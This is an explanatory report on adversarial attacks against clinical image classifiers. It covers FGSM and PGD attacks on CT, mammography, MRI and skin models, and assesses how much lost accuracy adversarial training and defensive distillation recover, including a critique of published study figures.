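# How far adversarial training and defensive distillation restore the performance of clinical machine learning models under attack

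## How attacks lower a clinical model's score, and how recovery is measured

Clinical machine learning models take in an X-ray, an electrocardiogram (ECG, the electrical trace of a heartbeat) or a doctor's note and return a diagnosis, a risk score or a decision on an insurance claim. Some do about as well as specialists on narrow tasks. But like nearly all machine learning models, they can be made to give wrong outputs by adversarial examples, which are inputs altered in small, carefully chosen ways. Researchers have proposed many defenses, including adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels, and defensive distillation, which trains a second model on the softened output probabilities of a first. It is easy to mismeasure how much of the lost performance either defense restores on a clinical task.

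The best-known medical example comes from *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), a policy article in *Science*. It shows a photograph of a benign mole that a neural network labels benign with more than 99% confidence. Adding a faint pattern that looks like static makes the network label the mole malignant with 100% confidence, although no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount and the mole looks the same to a human viewer. An optimisation procedure computed the pattern to disrupt this model's output, and the chance of such a pattern arising by accident is close to zero. The example is therefore not evidence that the classifier is inaccurate on ordinary photographs.

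Besides pixel noise, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues describe attacks that rotate a photograph or reword clinical notes. In their hypothetical example of rewording, an opioid-risk model's output drops from high to low when "back pain" becomes "lumbago" and "alcohol abuse" becomes "alcohol dependence".

### Who might want one, and whether anyone has done it

The motive for these attacks is mostly money. American insurers already run automated fraud detectors over billing codes, and doctors and hospitals already shape their codes to get past them. Finlayson and colleagues say that upcoding, which is billing for a more expensive service than the one performed, is rampant, and they put all medical fraud at $250 billion. They imagine an insurer that pays for removing a mole only if a melanoma classifier flags the photograph. Fraudsters first send photographs of other people's moles. When the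 insurer starts checking that the photographs belong to the patient, the fraudsters alter the patient's own photograph instead. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, a 2018 preprint by Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, adds that retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints. An insurer could therefore detect a swapped image in principle, but a perturbed image would still match the patient.

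A drug company could also perturb the scans taken after treatment so that an algorithm measures smaller tumours. An insurer could perturb mildly positive eye images to pay for fewer operations. All these attackers would do best to pick borderline cases, where specialists disagree and nobody can prove the output wrong.

A doctor who is certain that her patient needs an opioid might also word the record so that the insurer's model approves it. In *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, Slee (2019) objects that adversarial examples look surprisingly like the workarounds people use to fix a system's mistakes, and that the countermeasures in the *Science* article may do more harm than good. The objection is much weaker in the drug company's case, but it seems right for this doctor, because a defence that defeats her rewording preserves the error if the risk model is wrong about her patient.

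A brief search found no confirmed attack on a clinical model in real-world use. In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues wrote that advanced attacks "have yet to be found in the health care context", and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2019), to which two of them belonged, said that adversarial examples had yet to make a significant impact in the real world. The closest to a counterexample since then is AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* (2026), an unsigned web page claiming that someone altered 340 to 400 chest X-rays at an NHS trust in the East of England over about six weeks. The page names neither the trust nor the software vendor, and the search found no confirmation elsewhere, so it does not count as a documented case. Some attacks may have gone unnoticed, since radiologists may be unable to see the changes, as Dietrich, Gong and Patlas (2025) warn in *Adversarial artificial intelligence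 in radiology*.

Wholly fabricated images are a separate problem because they have no clean original whose correct prediction a defence could restore. The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists* described a 2026 study in which only 41% of radiologists who did not know the study's purpose spotted AI-generated X-rays unprompted. Almost all evidence about small perturbations of clinical inputs comes from laboratory attacks, usually on models the researchers trained themselves.

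### FGSM and PGD

Write $x$ for the clean input (a list of pixel values, say), $y$ for its correct label and $f_\theta$ for the model, with $\theta$ standing for the model's parameters. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, define an adversarial example $\hat{x}$ by

$$\hat{x} = x + \delta \quad\text{with}\quad f_\theta(\hat{x}) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad d(x, \hat{x}) \leq \epsilon.$$

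Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, $d$ is a measure of distance and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation limit. $d$ is usually the $\ell_\infty$ distance, the largest change to any one value, so $\epsilon$ is the most that the attacker may add to or subtract from any single pixel. If pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a limit of 0.02 allows a shift of about five of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. On a scale from −1 to 1, the same limit allows half that shift, so $\epsilon$ is hard to interpret unless the scale is also given.

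The attacker also needs a direction. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. Training lowers the loss by adjusting $\theta$. An attack leaves $\theta$ alone and raises the loss by adjusting $x$. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in a single step:

$$\hat{x} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x), y)\right).$$

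The gradient $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$ gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The sign function replaces each nonzero rate with +1 or −1, so the corresponding pixel moves up or down by exactly $\epsilon$.

Such a small nudge can do so much because there are so many pixels. To a first approximation the loss rises by

$$\epsilon \sum_i \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i} \right|,$$

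where $i$ runs over all the input values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 of them. Each may contribute next to nothing and the sum can still be large enough to carry the image across the boundary between two diagnoses.

That approximation holds only close to $x$. Further out the loss surface bends, and one long step may go the wrong way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

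$$\hat{x}^{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathbb{B}(x,\epsilon)}\left(\hat{x}^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{\hat{x}^t} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(\hat{x}^{t}), y)\right)\right).$$

The index $t$ counts the steps and $\alpha$ is the step size. $\mathbb{B}(x,\epsilon)$ is the set of all inputs within $\epsilon$ of the clean one, and $\Pi$ projects the result back into this set if a step leaves it. For the $\ell_\infty$ distance, projection clips each value to within $\epsilon$ of its clean value. If a pixel starts at 0.500, with $\epsilon = 0.02$ and $\alpha = 0.005$, four upward steps bring it to 0.520, and a fifth leaves it there. If the gradient changes sign along the way, PGD can reverse the pixel's direction, which FGSM can't do because it takes only one step. A defence can therefore work well against FGSM but badly against PGD at the same $\epsilon$.

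In the 2018 preprint, Finlayson and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD at $\epsilon = 0.02$ against three classifiers. One detected diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage from diabetes) in photographs of the back of the eye, another detected a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and the third detected melanoma in skin images. For each classifier, the team fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on public medical data after it had been pre-trained on everyday photographs.

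| Task | Clean accuracy | PGD computed on the model itself | PGD computed on another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | 91.0% | 0% | 0.01% |
| Chest | 94.9% | 0% | 15.1% |
| Skin | 87.6% | 0% | 37.9% |

When the attack used each model's own gradients, the models misclassified every test image, with an average confidence of 100% in their wrong answers. A 2024 survey by Dong and colleagues cites several studies that found medical images more vulnerable to attack than natural ones.

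### What the attacker knows

The two attack columns differ only in which model's gradients the attacker used. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the target model's parameters and gradients. This is the harsher test, and researchers can easily run it on their own models, but few outsiders would have that access to a hospital's software. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the adversarial examples on a substitute model and submits them to the real one. The attack works because models trained on the same task tend to have similar boundaries between classes. The substitute in the 2018 experiment had the same architecture as its target, so the attacker still knew a good deal about the target.

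Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems*, regard attacks without full access to the target model as the most realistic case for medical imaging. Such attacks are usually built on a substitute model and then transferred to the target. They tested different substitutes on eye photographs, chest X-rays and slides of lymph-node tissue. Pre-training on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, could make transfer dramatically more effective, even between different architectures. Attacks were considerably weaker when the substitute and target were trained on different data, and weaker still when their architectures also differed. A hospital model that starts from a common pre-trained network and learns from a public dataset is thus a much easier target than one trained on private data. The result of a transfer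 attack therefore depends on the choice of substitute as well as on the defence.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence in use. It is needed because a defence may flatten the gradient around the training images without moving the boundary between classes. FGSM and PGD then have no useful direction to follow, so accuracy under attack looks excellent even though adversarial examples are as close to the clean images as before. An attacker who knows about the flattening can maximise a different loss that still has a slope, or use gradients from an undefended model. In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues cited an analysis that had quickly broken a series of promising defences of this type. In 2021, Bortsova and colleagues reported that almost all defences worked only against some attacks, did little against very small perturbations, or failed once the attacker knew of them.

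AutoAttack is a standard set of four strong attacks. Three use gradients, and the fourth only queries the model's outputs. A model gets credit for an input only if it answers correctly under all four. Using a standard set removes the temptation for researchers to tune an attack badly against their own defence. But because the set is the same for every model, it does not replace an attack designed for a particular defence.

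The attacks described so far change the inputs to a trained model whose parameters stay fixed. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* distinguishes these evasion attacks, which influence predictions during deployment, from poisoning attacks, which manipulate the training data. Karolinska Institutet (2026), the Swedish medical university, describes a review of security studies, several of which reported that 100 to 500 poisoned samples could compromise a system in some settings. In one of the review's scenarios, which the institute labels hypothetical, patients coordinate to give scripted histories to an AI note-taker.

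Adversarial training and defensive distillation were not designed to counter data poisoning. Adversarial training treats the label of each training image as correct, so the defended model also learns from false labels. Distillation trains a second model on the outputs of a first, so the second model also learns whatever the first learned from bad data. A good result for either defence is therefore evidence only about attacks at prediction time.

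### Recovered share and clean cost

Judging a defence takes four numbers: the accuracy on clean inputs and the accuracy on attacked inputs, each without the defence and with it. Papers often put the defended model's attacked accuracy up front, and on its own it is nearly useless. A score of 70% under attack is a triumph if the undefended model scored 5% and a disappointment if it scored 68%. An invented example:

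| | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Without the defence | 90% | 40% |
| With the defence | 85% | 70% |

The attack took 50 points from the undefended model. The defence brought the attacked score up by 30. The recovered share is the ratio of the two:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{defended attacked} - \text{undefended attacked}}{\text{undefended clean} - \text{undefended attacked}} = \frac{70 - 40}{90 - 40} = 60\%.$$

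The clean cost is what the defence takes away when nobody is attacking:

$$\text{clean cost} = \text{undefended clean} - \text{defended clean} = 90 - 85 = 5 \text{ points}.$$

The recovered share was calculated for this report from the scores that studies publish, and is not a standard metric. The same formula works for any score that an attack lowers, such as sensitivity (the fraction of diseased patients whom the model flags). The share is negative if the defence lowers the score further, and unstable if the attack did little damage, because the denominator is then close to zero.

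Each point of accuracy that a defense loses on clean inputs lowers the maximum share it can recover, because an attacker who may change an input may also leave it alone. Under a worst-case attack, the defended model therefore cannot score higher than it does on clean inputs. In the example, this caps the attacked accuracy at 85% and the recovered share at 45/50, or 90%. The loss on clean inputs also affects all of a clinic's patients, whether or not anyone attacks the model.

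A recovered share can only be interpreted alongside the attack used to measure it. The skin classifier from the 2018 preprint had a clean accuracy of 87.6%, which fell to 0% under the white-box attack and 37.9% under the transfer attack. If a defended version scored 60% under attack, its recovered share would be 68% for the white-box attack but 44% for the transfer attack. A white-box score for the defended model also requires new adversarial examples made with that model's own gradients. If researchers reuse examples built on the undefended model, they are testing the defence against a transfer attack, even if they call it white-box.

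The perturbation limit, $\epsilon$, matters as much. At $\epsilon = 0$ there is nothing to recover. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an attacker at $\epsilon = 0.5$ can turn every image the same flat grey, so no training method can recover a diagnosis. Between these limits, a defended model's score falls as $\epsilon$ grows, so the shares of lost performance recovered in studies with different limits should not be ranked together.

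Accuracy can hide the damage from an attack when the disease is rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients have a cancer. An undefended model finds 18 of them and correctly clears 931 of the 980 healthy patients, for an accuracy of 94.9%. An attacker then perturbs the images of the patients with cancer so that the model finds only 2. Sensitivity falls from 90% to 10%, but accuracy falls only to 93.3%. A defended model under the same attack also finds only 2 of the 20 but clears 951 of the healthy patients, which raises accuracy to 95.3%. The formula then gives a recovered share of 125%, although the defence finds no more of the cancers. If sensitivity is used instead of accuracy, the recovered share is zero.

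As a control in their 2018 study, Finlayson and colleagues pasted patches made from ordinary, unoptimised images onto chest X-rays. Accuracy fell only from 94.9% to 92.1%, but the AUROC fell from 0.937 to 0.539. The AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random diseased patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues also found that robustness results on chest X-rays vary with the metric, dataset and architecture. When a study reports sensitivity or AUROC under attack, those values should go into the formula first.

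## Adversarial training of cancer classifiers on CT, mammography and MRI

Ordinary training looks for the parameters that give the lowest average loss on the training images as they stand. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has done the worst that the perturbation limit allows to each image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this goal into one formula:

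$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\right].$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data $\mathcal{D}$. The maximum inside the brackets is the highest loss an attacker can cause with an allowed perturbation, and the minimum outside means that training looks for the model with the lowest average of that loss. Suppose model A has an average loss of 0.1 on clean images and 5 on attacked ones, while model B has 0.3 and 0.6. Model A is better under ordinary training, which minimises the loss on clean images, but model B is better under adversarial training because its loss on attacked images is lower.

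If adversarial training could find the worst allowed perturbation of each training image and still bring the loss close to zero, no allowed perturbation could fool the model on those images. In practice, PGD finds only a local maximum of the loss, and a higher one may exist. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, without outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is good evidence, but it comes from handwritten digits and small photographs of objects, and it doesn't rule out rare perturbations with a higher loss that gradients don't lead to.

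### One training step and its cost

A single step of adversarial training runs as follows.

1. Take a batch of labelled images, say 128 scans.
2. Hold the parameters fixed and run PGD on each image, usually from a random starting point within $\epsilon$ of the clean one.
3. Give the attacked images their original, correct labels and compute the loss on them.
4. Hold the attacked images fixed and move the parameters a little in the direction that lowers this loss.

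The model changes slightly after each batch, so the attack has to be run again for the next one. Stored adversarial examples would soon be out of date.

The update in step 4 treats the worst perturbation as a constant, even though it depends on the parameters. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds for neural networks, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues.

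The trainer has to choose the perturbation limit $\epsilon$, the number of inner steps and the share of clean images in each batch. The networks of Mądry and colleagues resisted attacks up to the limit used in training, but the digit classifier's accuracy dropped sharply soon beyond it. A larger training limit therefore protects over a wider range, but it also makes the task harder to learn. A small network trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to the same class, although ordinary training of the same network produced an accurate classifier.

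More inner steps bring the attack closer to the true maximum of the loss. Mądry and colleagues used only 40 steps for digits and 7 for object photographs because the loss levelled off quickly.

The third choice is how many clean images to keep in the batch. Li, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Perturbation-Adaptive Adversarial Training on Medical Image Classification*, compared the options on a public set of skin-lesion images, with a limit on the total size of the perturbation instead of on each pixel:

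| Training (three widely used networks) | Clean accuracy | 20 steps of PGD | 20 steps of iterated FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 75.8% | 12.0% | 0.04% |
| Attacked images only | 70.4% | 63.1% | 54.0% |
| Both | 71.7% | 60.2% | 45.9% |

Mixing recovered about one point on clean images but lost three to eight points under attack. Li and colleagues' method, which lowers the limit for images near the boundary between classes and raises it for the rest, did slightly better than either on clean images (71.9%) and under PGD (65.5%).

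Adversarial training takes more computation than standard training because each PGD step needs a forward and backward pass through the network, which is roughly the work of an ordinary parameter update. With 7 inner steps, an update on attacked images takes about eight times as much computation as a normal one, or about 4.5 times on average if half of the batch stays clean. Li and colleagues put the overhead at 2 to 10 times standard training. The ImageNet training run in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) needed 53 machines working in parallel. A hospital dataset of a few thousand scans is far smaller, so the extra computation is inconvenient but seldom prohibitive. The finished model runs as fast as an undefended one.

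### Label leakage

Adversarial training with FGSM uses a single-step inner attack and takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training. Early work used this method, but its results looked better than they were.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio found in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) that models trained on FGSM images scored much higher on FGSM images than on clean ones, so the attack was making the task easier for these models. They attributed this to label leakage. FGSM uses the correct label to decide which way to change each pixel, and because it does so in a single step, the changes form a simple, regular pattern. If malignant scans tend to receive one pattern and benign scans another, a model can learn to classify the pattern instead of the tissue. It then does very well on an FGSM test, which adds the same patterns to the test images, but fails on PGD perturbations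 at the same $\epsilon$, which don't contain them.

The effect vanished when Kurakin and his co-authors built the attacks without the correct label, and they advised against testing with FGSM. But the label can't fully explain the effect, because the experiments in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) produced inflated scores even without true labels. After one-step training, a small step in the direction meant to raise the loss sometimes lowered it. Tramèr and colleagues showed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) that a model can get a low loss on one-step attacks by bending its loss surface until the straight-line approximation FGSM relies on points the wrong way. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attack with several steps finds them. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), this distortion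 of the gradient accounted for most of the apparent robustness of one-step training.

How much the choice between FGSM and PGD training matters depends on $\epsilon$. Mądry and colleagues found that when $\epsilon$ is large, FGSM-trained networks did poorly on clean images and had no resistance to PGD. When $\epsilon$ is small, the loss surface is often nearly linear, so FGSM and PGD produce similar images and one-step FGSM training is reasonable. The simplest check is to test the defended model with both attacks, and a wide gap between its FGSM and PGD scores is a bad sign.

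### The oncology study

Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by training with PGD in *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models*, a medRxiv preprint from Yale. They built three classifiers to separate cancer from no cancer, one each on 2,600 lung nodules from CT scans, 1,696 lesions from mammograms, and 4,000 brain MRI images from 831 patients with brain metastases. All three started from VGG16, a standard image network with pre-trained weights. The team held back about a third of the images for testing and balanced the classes, so guessing would score about 50%. The figures here are from the June 2021 preprint; a journal version appeared in *JCO Clinical Cancer Informatics* in March 2022 as *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Robustness of Deep Learning Models*.

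Clean accuracy was 75.4% for CT, 76.4% for mammography and 93.6% for MRI. PGD lowered accuracy more than the other two attacks tested, FGSM and the basic iterative method (BIM), a close relative of PGD. At perturbation limits of 0.004 to 0.006, PGD reduced accuracy to 25.6% for CT, 23.6% for mammography and 6.4% for MRI.

Under the strongest attack, each model's accuracy was equal or close to its error rate on clean images. The two figures were both 23.57% for the mammography model and both 6.36% for the MRI model. The CT model made errors on 24.6% of clean images and had 25.6% accuracy under attack. The attack probably pushed every image away from the model's own prediction, whatever the correct label was. With only two classes, this makes each right answer wrong and each wrong answer right. An attack that pushed images away from the correct label would leave the wrong answers unchanged,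 and accuracy would fall to nearly zero, as it did for the three classifiers in Finlayson and colleagues' 2018 paper.

MRI accuracy therefore fell furthest, to 6.4%, almost entirely because its clean accuracy was highest, which gave the attack the most correct answers to invert. The drop doesn't show that MRI classifiers are unusually fragile. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a later review, cites the three scores at a limit of 0.004 as evidence that such models rely on fine statistical patterns that clinicians cannot see. The models may well rely on such patterns, but the difference between 6.4% and 25.6% is not evidence that they do.

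For the defence, Joel and colleagues filled half of each training batch with clean images and half with PGD images made in 7 steps. They published the scores before and after at a test limit of 0.002, and the recovered share follows from those and the clean accuracies:

| Images | Attack | Undefended | Adversarially trained | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT (clean 75.4%) | FGSM | 34.6% | 70.8% | 89% |
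| | BIM | 27.7% | 68.9% | 86% |
| | PGD | 26.9% | 67.7% | 84% |
| Mammography (clean 76.4%) | FGSM | 30.0% | 64.3% | 74% |
| | BIM | 28.6% | 63.6% | 73% |
| | PGD | 27.7% | 63.4% | 73% |
| MRI (clean 93.6%) | FGSM | 56.4% | 88.6% | 87% |
| | BIM | 29.0% | 87.4% | 90% |
| | PGD | 24.3% | 87.2% | 91% |

None of the models regained its original accuracy. Under PGD, the MRI model remained 6 points short, the CT model 8 and the mammography model 13. The defended models' FGSM and PGD scores are within about 3 points of each other, so there is no sign of the label leakage that one-step training produces. The mammography model recovered 73% of the accuracy it lost, but it is still only 13 points above the 50% expected from random guessing on these balanced classes.

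The preprint's text reports larger gains than its tables, 42.9 points for CT and 73.2 for MRI, but the accuracies printed beside those gains differ by only 40.8 and 62.9 points. The MRI figure can't come from this test, because adding 73.2 points to 24.3% would put the defended model at 97.5%, above its clean accuracy before the defence. Both gains may come from a different perturbation limit. An earlier version from January 2021, *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Deep Learning Models for Oncologic Images*, reported maximum gains of 48, 29 and 53 points for CT, mammography and MRI, using 1,702 CT images instead of 2,600. The MRI gain differs by about 20 points between versions of the same study, which is a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

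### Why MRI recovered most and mammography least

The training settings explain at least part of the difference between the three kinds of image in the table, so it is not a reliable ranking of them. Joel and colleagues trained the MRI model with a limit of 0.004, the CT model with 0.003 and the mammography model with 0.002, and then tested all three at 0.002. The MRI model was therefore trained on perturbations up to twice the size of those in the test, while the mammography model was tested at its training limit. The recovered shares under PGD follow the same order as the training limits.

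Other settings support the same conclusion. The mammography model had the fewest training images and the smallest ones (116 pixels on a side, against 224), and it trained for 100 passes through the data, against 200 for the CT and MRI models. Its test set was also small, at about 565 images (a third of 1,696 lesions). This gives the 63.4% a margin of error of roughly 4 points either way, so the gap to CT is not much larger than chance could produce. The tables give neither confidence intervals nor repeat runs.

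Still, the MRI task was probably easier to defend. In the January version, the team described it as telling slices with a tumour from slices of normal brain, and they had excluded metastases under 5 mm. The CT and mammography models had to judge whether a visible nodule or lesion was malignant, and the labels for some CT nodules came only from a consensus among radiologists. Images in an easier task tend to sit further from the boundary between the classes, so an attack needs a larger perturbation to move them across it.

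For each test image, Joel and colleagues found the smallest PGD limit that changed the undefended model's prediction. For the most sensitive fifth of images, the prediction changed at limits below 0.0003 for CT, 0.00025 for mammography and 0.0006 for MRI. Removing these images raised accuracy on the remaining clean images by 4 to 6 points, because the model often misclassifies the most sensitive images even without an attack. At a limit of 0.001, accuracy under PGD was 61.4% for MRI, 41.8% for CT and 45.4% for mammography. The MRI model therefore tolerated roughly twice as large a perturbation before adversarial training, and it was also trained at the largest limit. The study reports only one training limit per kind of image, which makes it impossible to separate the two effects.

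Some evidence suggests that mammography classifiers can be defended. AuntMinnie's *Novel method aims to stop white-box, black-box attacks on AI diagnosis models* describes another breast cancer classifier whose AUROC fell from 0.668 to 0.415 under PGD and rose to 0.673 with a different defence, a recovered share of 102%. But an AUROC of 0.668 is weak, so there was little performance to restore.

Joel and colleagues also ran the same attacks on digits and object photographs. At $\epsilon = 0.002$, PGD lowered the object classifier's accuracy by only about 4 points and barely affected the digit classifier, and they concluded that cancer images are more vulnerable than ordinary ones. They suggested that this is because medical images are highly standardised, so a small perturbation distorts their internal representation more, and because the networks are too large for the task. Input size also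 explains part of the gap. Their CT and MRI inputs had about 150,000 values each and the object photographs about 3,000, so at the same $\epsilon$ an attack on a scan can combine about fifty times as many small changes. Input size can't explain the whole gap, because the mammograms had only about 40,000 values and their classifier was no more robust than the CT one.

### How hard the test was

The models were trained and mainly tested against the same attack, PGD, with 7 steps in training and 10 in testing, each a quarter of the perturbation limit. BIM differs from PGD here in little more than step size, and FGSM is a weaker attack of the same kind. Because the three attacks are so similar, the table's nine rows are closer to three separate results than to nine. Joel and colleagues acknowledged that they had used only first-order attacks, which rely on the gradient. They did not try an attack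 that uses only the model's outputs, one designed around the defence, or AutoAttack.

Stronger versions of PGD would probably have lowered the defended models' accuracy by a few more percentage points. When Mądry and colleagues raised the number of test steps from 7 to 20 on their object classifier, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 45.8%. On their digit classifier, going from 40 steps and one start to 100 steps and 20 random starts lowered it from 93.2% to 89.3%. A collapse in accuracy seems unlikely because, according to the January version of the oncology study, PGD training was one of the few defences that still worked after other researchers broke a whole group of them with new attacks.

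A more serious doubt is whether Joel and colleagues generated new attacks against the defended models. Their preprint reports that they compared accuracy on adversarial samples before and after adversarial training. This could mean that they computed new perturbations from the defended model's gradients, or that they reused the images that had fooled the undefended model, which would be only a transfer attack. A transfer attack can be much weaker. The defended object classifier of Mądry and colleagues scored 50.0% on PGD images made with its own gradients and 86.0% on PGD images made with an undefended copy, close to its clean accuracy of 87.3%. If Joel and colleagues reused the old images, their recovered shares of 73% to 91% are weak evidence of how the models would perform against a white-box attacker.

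The attack also appears to have turned wrong answers into correct ones, which makes the shares less certain. An attack that pushed predictions away from the correct label would have lowered the undefended scores, and also the defended scores wherever the original attack had corrected a mistake. Without the defended models' error rates on clean images, we can't tell which scores would fall more, so the true share may be higher or lower than the one in the table.

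Those error rates are missing because neither the text nor the tables include accuracy on clean images after adversarial training. The training probably lowered it, since mixed training lowered clean accuracy by about 4 points in Li and colleagues' work on skin images.

The perturbation limit was also very small, at 0.002. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the attack settings imply, this is about half a grey step in an ordinary 8-bit image. It is a tenth of the limit that Finlayson and colleagues used, provided that both teams scaled their pixels alike. Joel and colleagues reported that the defence helped less as the perturbations grew, and they called their results "still far from satisfactory". They could not simply raise the training limit to match, because beyond a certain size the models stopped learning and did badly on both clean and attacked images.

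## Defensive distillation: the method, the first results and the attacks that broke it

Unlike adversarial training, which needs a new attack on every batch of images, defensive distillation uses no adversarial examples. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed training one network and then using the labels it produces to train a second network on the same inputs. They adapted the idea from ordinary distillation, which Hinton and colleagues had used to compress large networks into small ones. In the defensive version, both networks have the same design because the purpose is to resist attacks, not to save computation.

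### The procedure

The last layer of a classifier turns raw scores, one per class, into probabilities. Write $z_i$ for the score of class $i$ and $T$ for the temperature. The probability of class $i$ is

$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_{l} e^{z_l(x)/T}}.$$

Ordinary networks use $T = 1$. A higher temperature brings the scores closer together before the exponential function spreads them out, so the probabilities come out softer:

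| Raw score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.00005 | 0.25 |

The temperature does not change the ranking of the classes, so a given network predicts the same label at any temperature. Defensive distillation uses temperature in four steps.

1. Train a first network on the correct labels at a high temperature, say $T = 20$.
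2. Run this network on every training image at the same temperature and record its probabilities as soft labels.
3. Train a second network of the same design on the same images with the soft labels, again at $T = 20$.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

A soft label carries more information than an ordinary one. Papernot and colleagues give the example of a badly written 7, which the first network might rate as 0.6 likely to be a 7 and 0.4 likely to be a 1. The ordinary label is 7, and training on it pushes the network towards certainty about an ambiguous image. Papernot and colleagues expected soft labels to stop the second network from fitting the training images too closely, so that its output would vary more smoothly around them.

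The theory behind defensive distillation was weak. The second network's loss is lowest when it reproduces the first network's probabilities exactly, so perfect training would yield a copy of the first network, at least on the training images. Papernot and colleagues acknowledged this and relied on real training being imperfect. The practical case was better, because distillation requires one extra training run and doesn't slow the finished model down, although it only works for models whose last layer has a temperature to adjust.

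### Why a higher temperature shrinks the gradient

FGSM and PGD need to know how the output responds to each pixel. Differentiating the formula above with respect to the input gives

$$\nabla_x F_i = \frac{1}{T}\, F_i \left(\nabla_x z_i - \sum_l F_l\, \nabla_x z_l\right).$$

For each pixel, the bracket compares the rate at which the score of class $i$ rises with the average rate over all classes, weighted by their probabilities. The factor $1/T$ appears because the formula divides every score by $T$. At very high temperatures, all the probabilities approach $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of classes, so the rest of the expression approaches a fixed value and the gradient falls in proportion to $1/T$.

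For fixed scores, raising $T$ can make these gradients larger or smaller, although Papernot and colleagues state that it always makes them smaller. In the example with scores of 10, 5 and 0, the top probability changes by 0.0067 per unit of its own score at $T = 1$, by 0.0122 at $T = 20$ and by 0.0023 at $T = 100$. The first figure is low because the top probability is already 99.3%, so small changes in the scores barely alter it.

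The argument also has a gap, because the derivation applies to a network running at temperature $T$, but step 4 sets the temperature back to 1. Papernot and colleagues supposed that training had stored the low sensitivity in the network's weights and left a formal analysis to future work.

### The original results

They tested the defence on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Each has ten classes. Their attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), changes a few input values a lot, whereas FGSM and PGD change all of them a little. It works out which values would do most to move the image into a chosen wrong class, sets those to a fixed high value, and repeats. The attack gave up after 112 changed values, which is about 14% of a digit image and under 4% of a photograph. The team took 100 images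 from each collection and tried to push each one into all nine wrong classes. These are the shares of the 900 attempts that succeeded:

| Training temperature | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91.00% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67.00% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

If performance is measured as the share of attack attempts that fail, distillation at $T = 100$ recovered 99.5% of the loss on digits and 94% on photographs. Clean accuracy barely changed. At $T = 20$, it fell from 99.51% to 99.05% on digits and rose from 80.95% to 81.39% on photographs.

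At $T = 1$, the attack worked about as well as it did without distillation, even though the second network still learned from the first one's outputs. Training on another network's outputs therefore gives little protection unless the temperature is high.

Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, added a test with FGSM on the digits. At $\epsilon = 0.3$, the attack's success rate was 88.03% without distillation and under 1.5% with distillation at $T = 100$.

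Papernot and colleagues also measured the gradients directly in the 2015 paper. The average gradient was smaller than $10^{-40}$ for 8 of the 10,000 test photographs without distillation and for 7,908 with distillation at $T = 100$. They took this as a sign that the network had become smoother. They wrote that if an attacker knew about the defence, "it is not clear how he could exploit this".

### Why the attacks stalled

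A gradient below $10^{-40}$ is far too small to be a sign of smoothness. The photographs' input values spanned only about five units, so if the output changed that slowly everywhere, it would be nearly the same for every photograph. But the network did tell cats from ships, so its output must have been almost perfectly flat around most images and changed abruptly somewhere between them.

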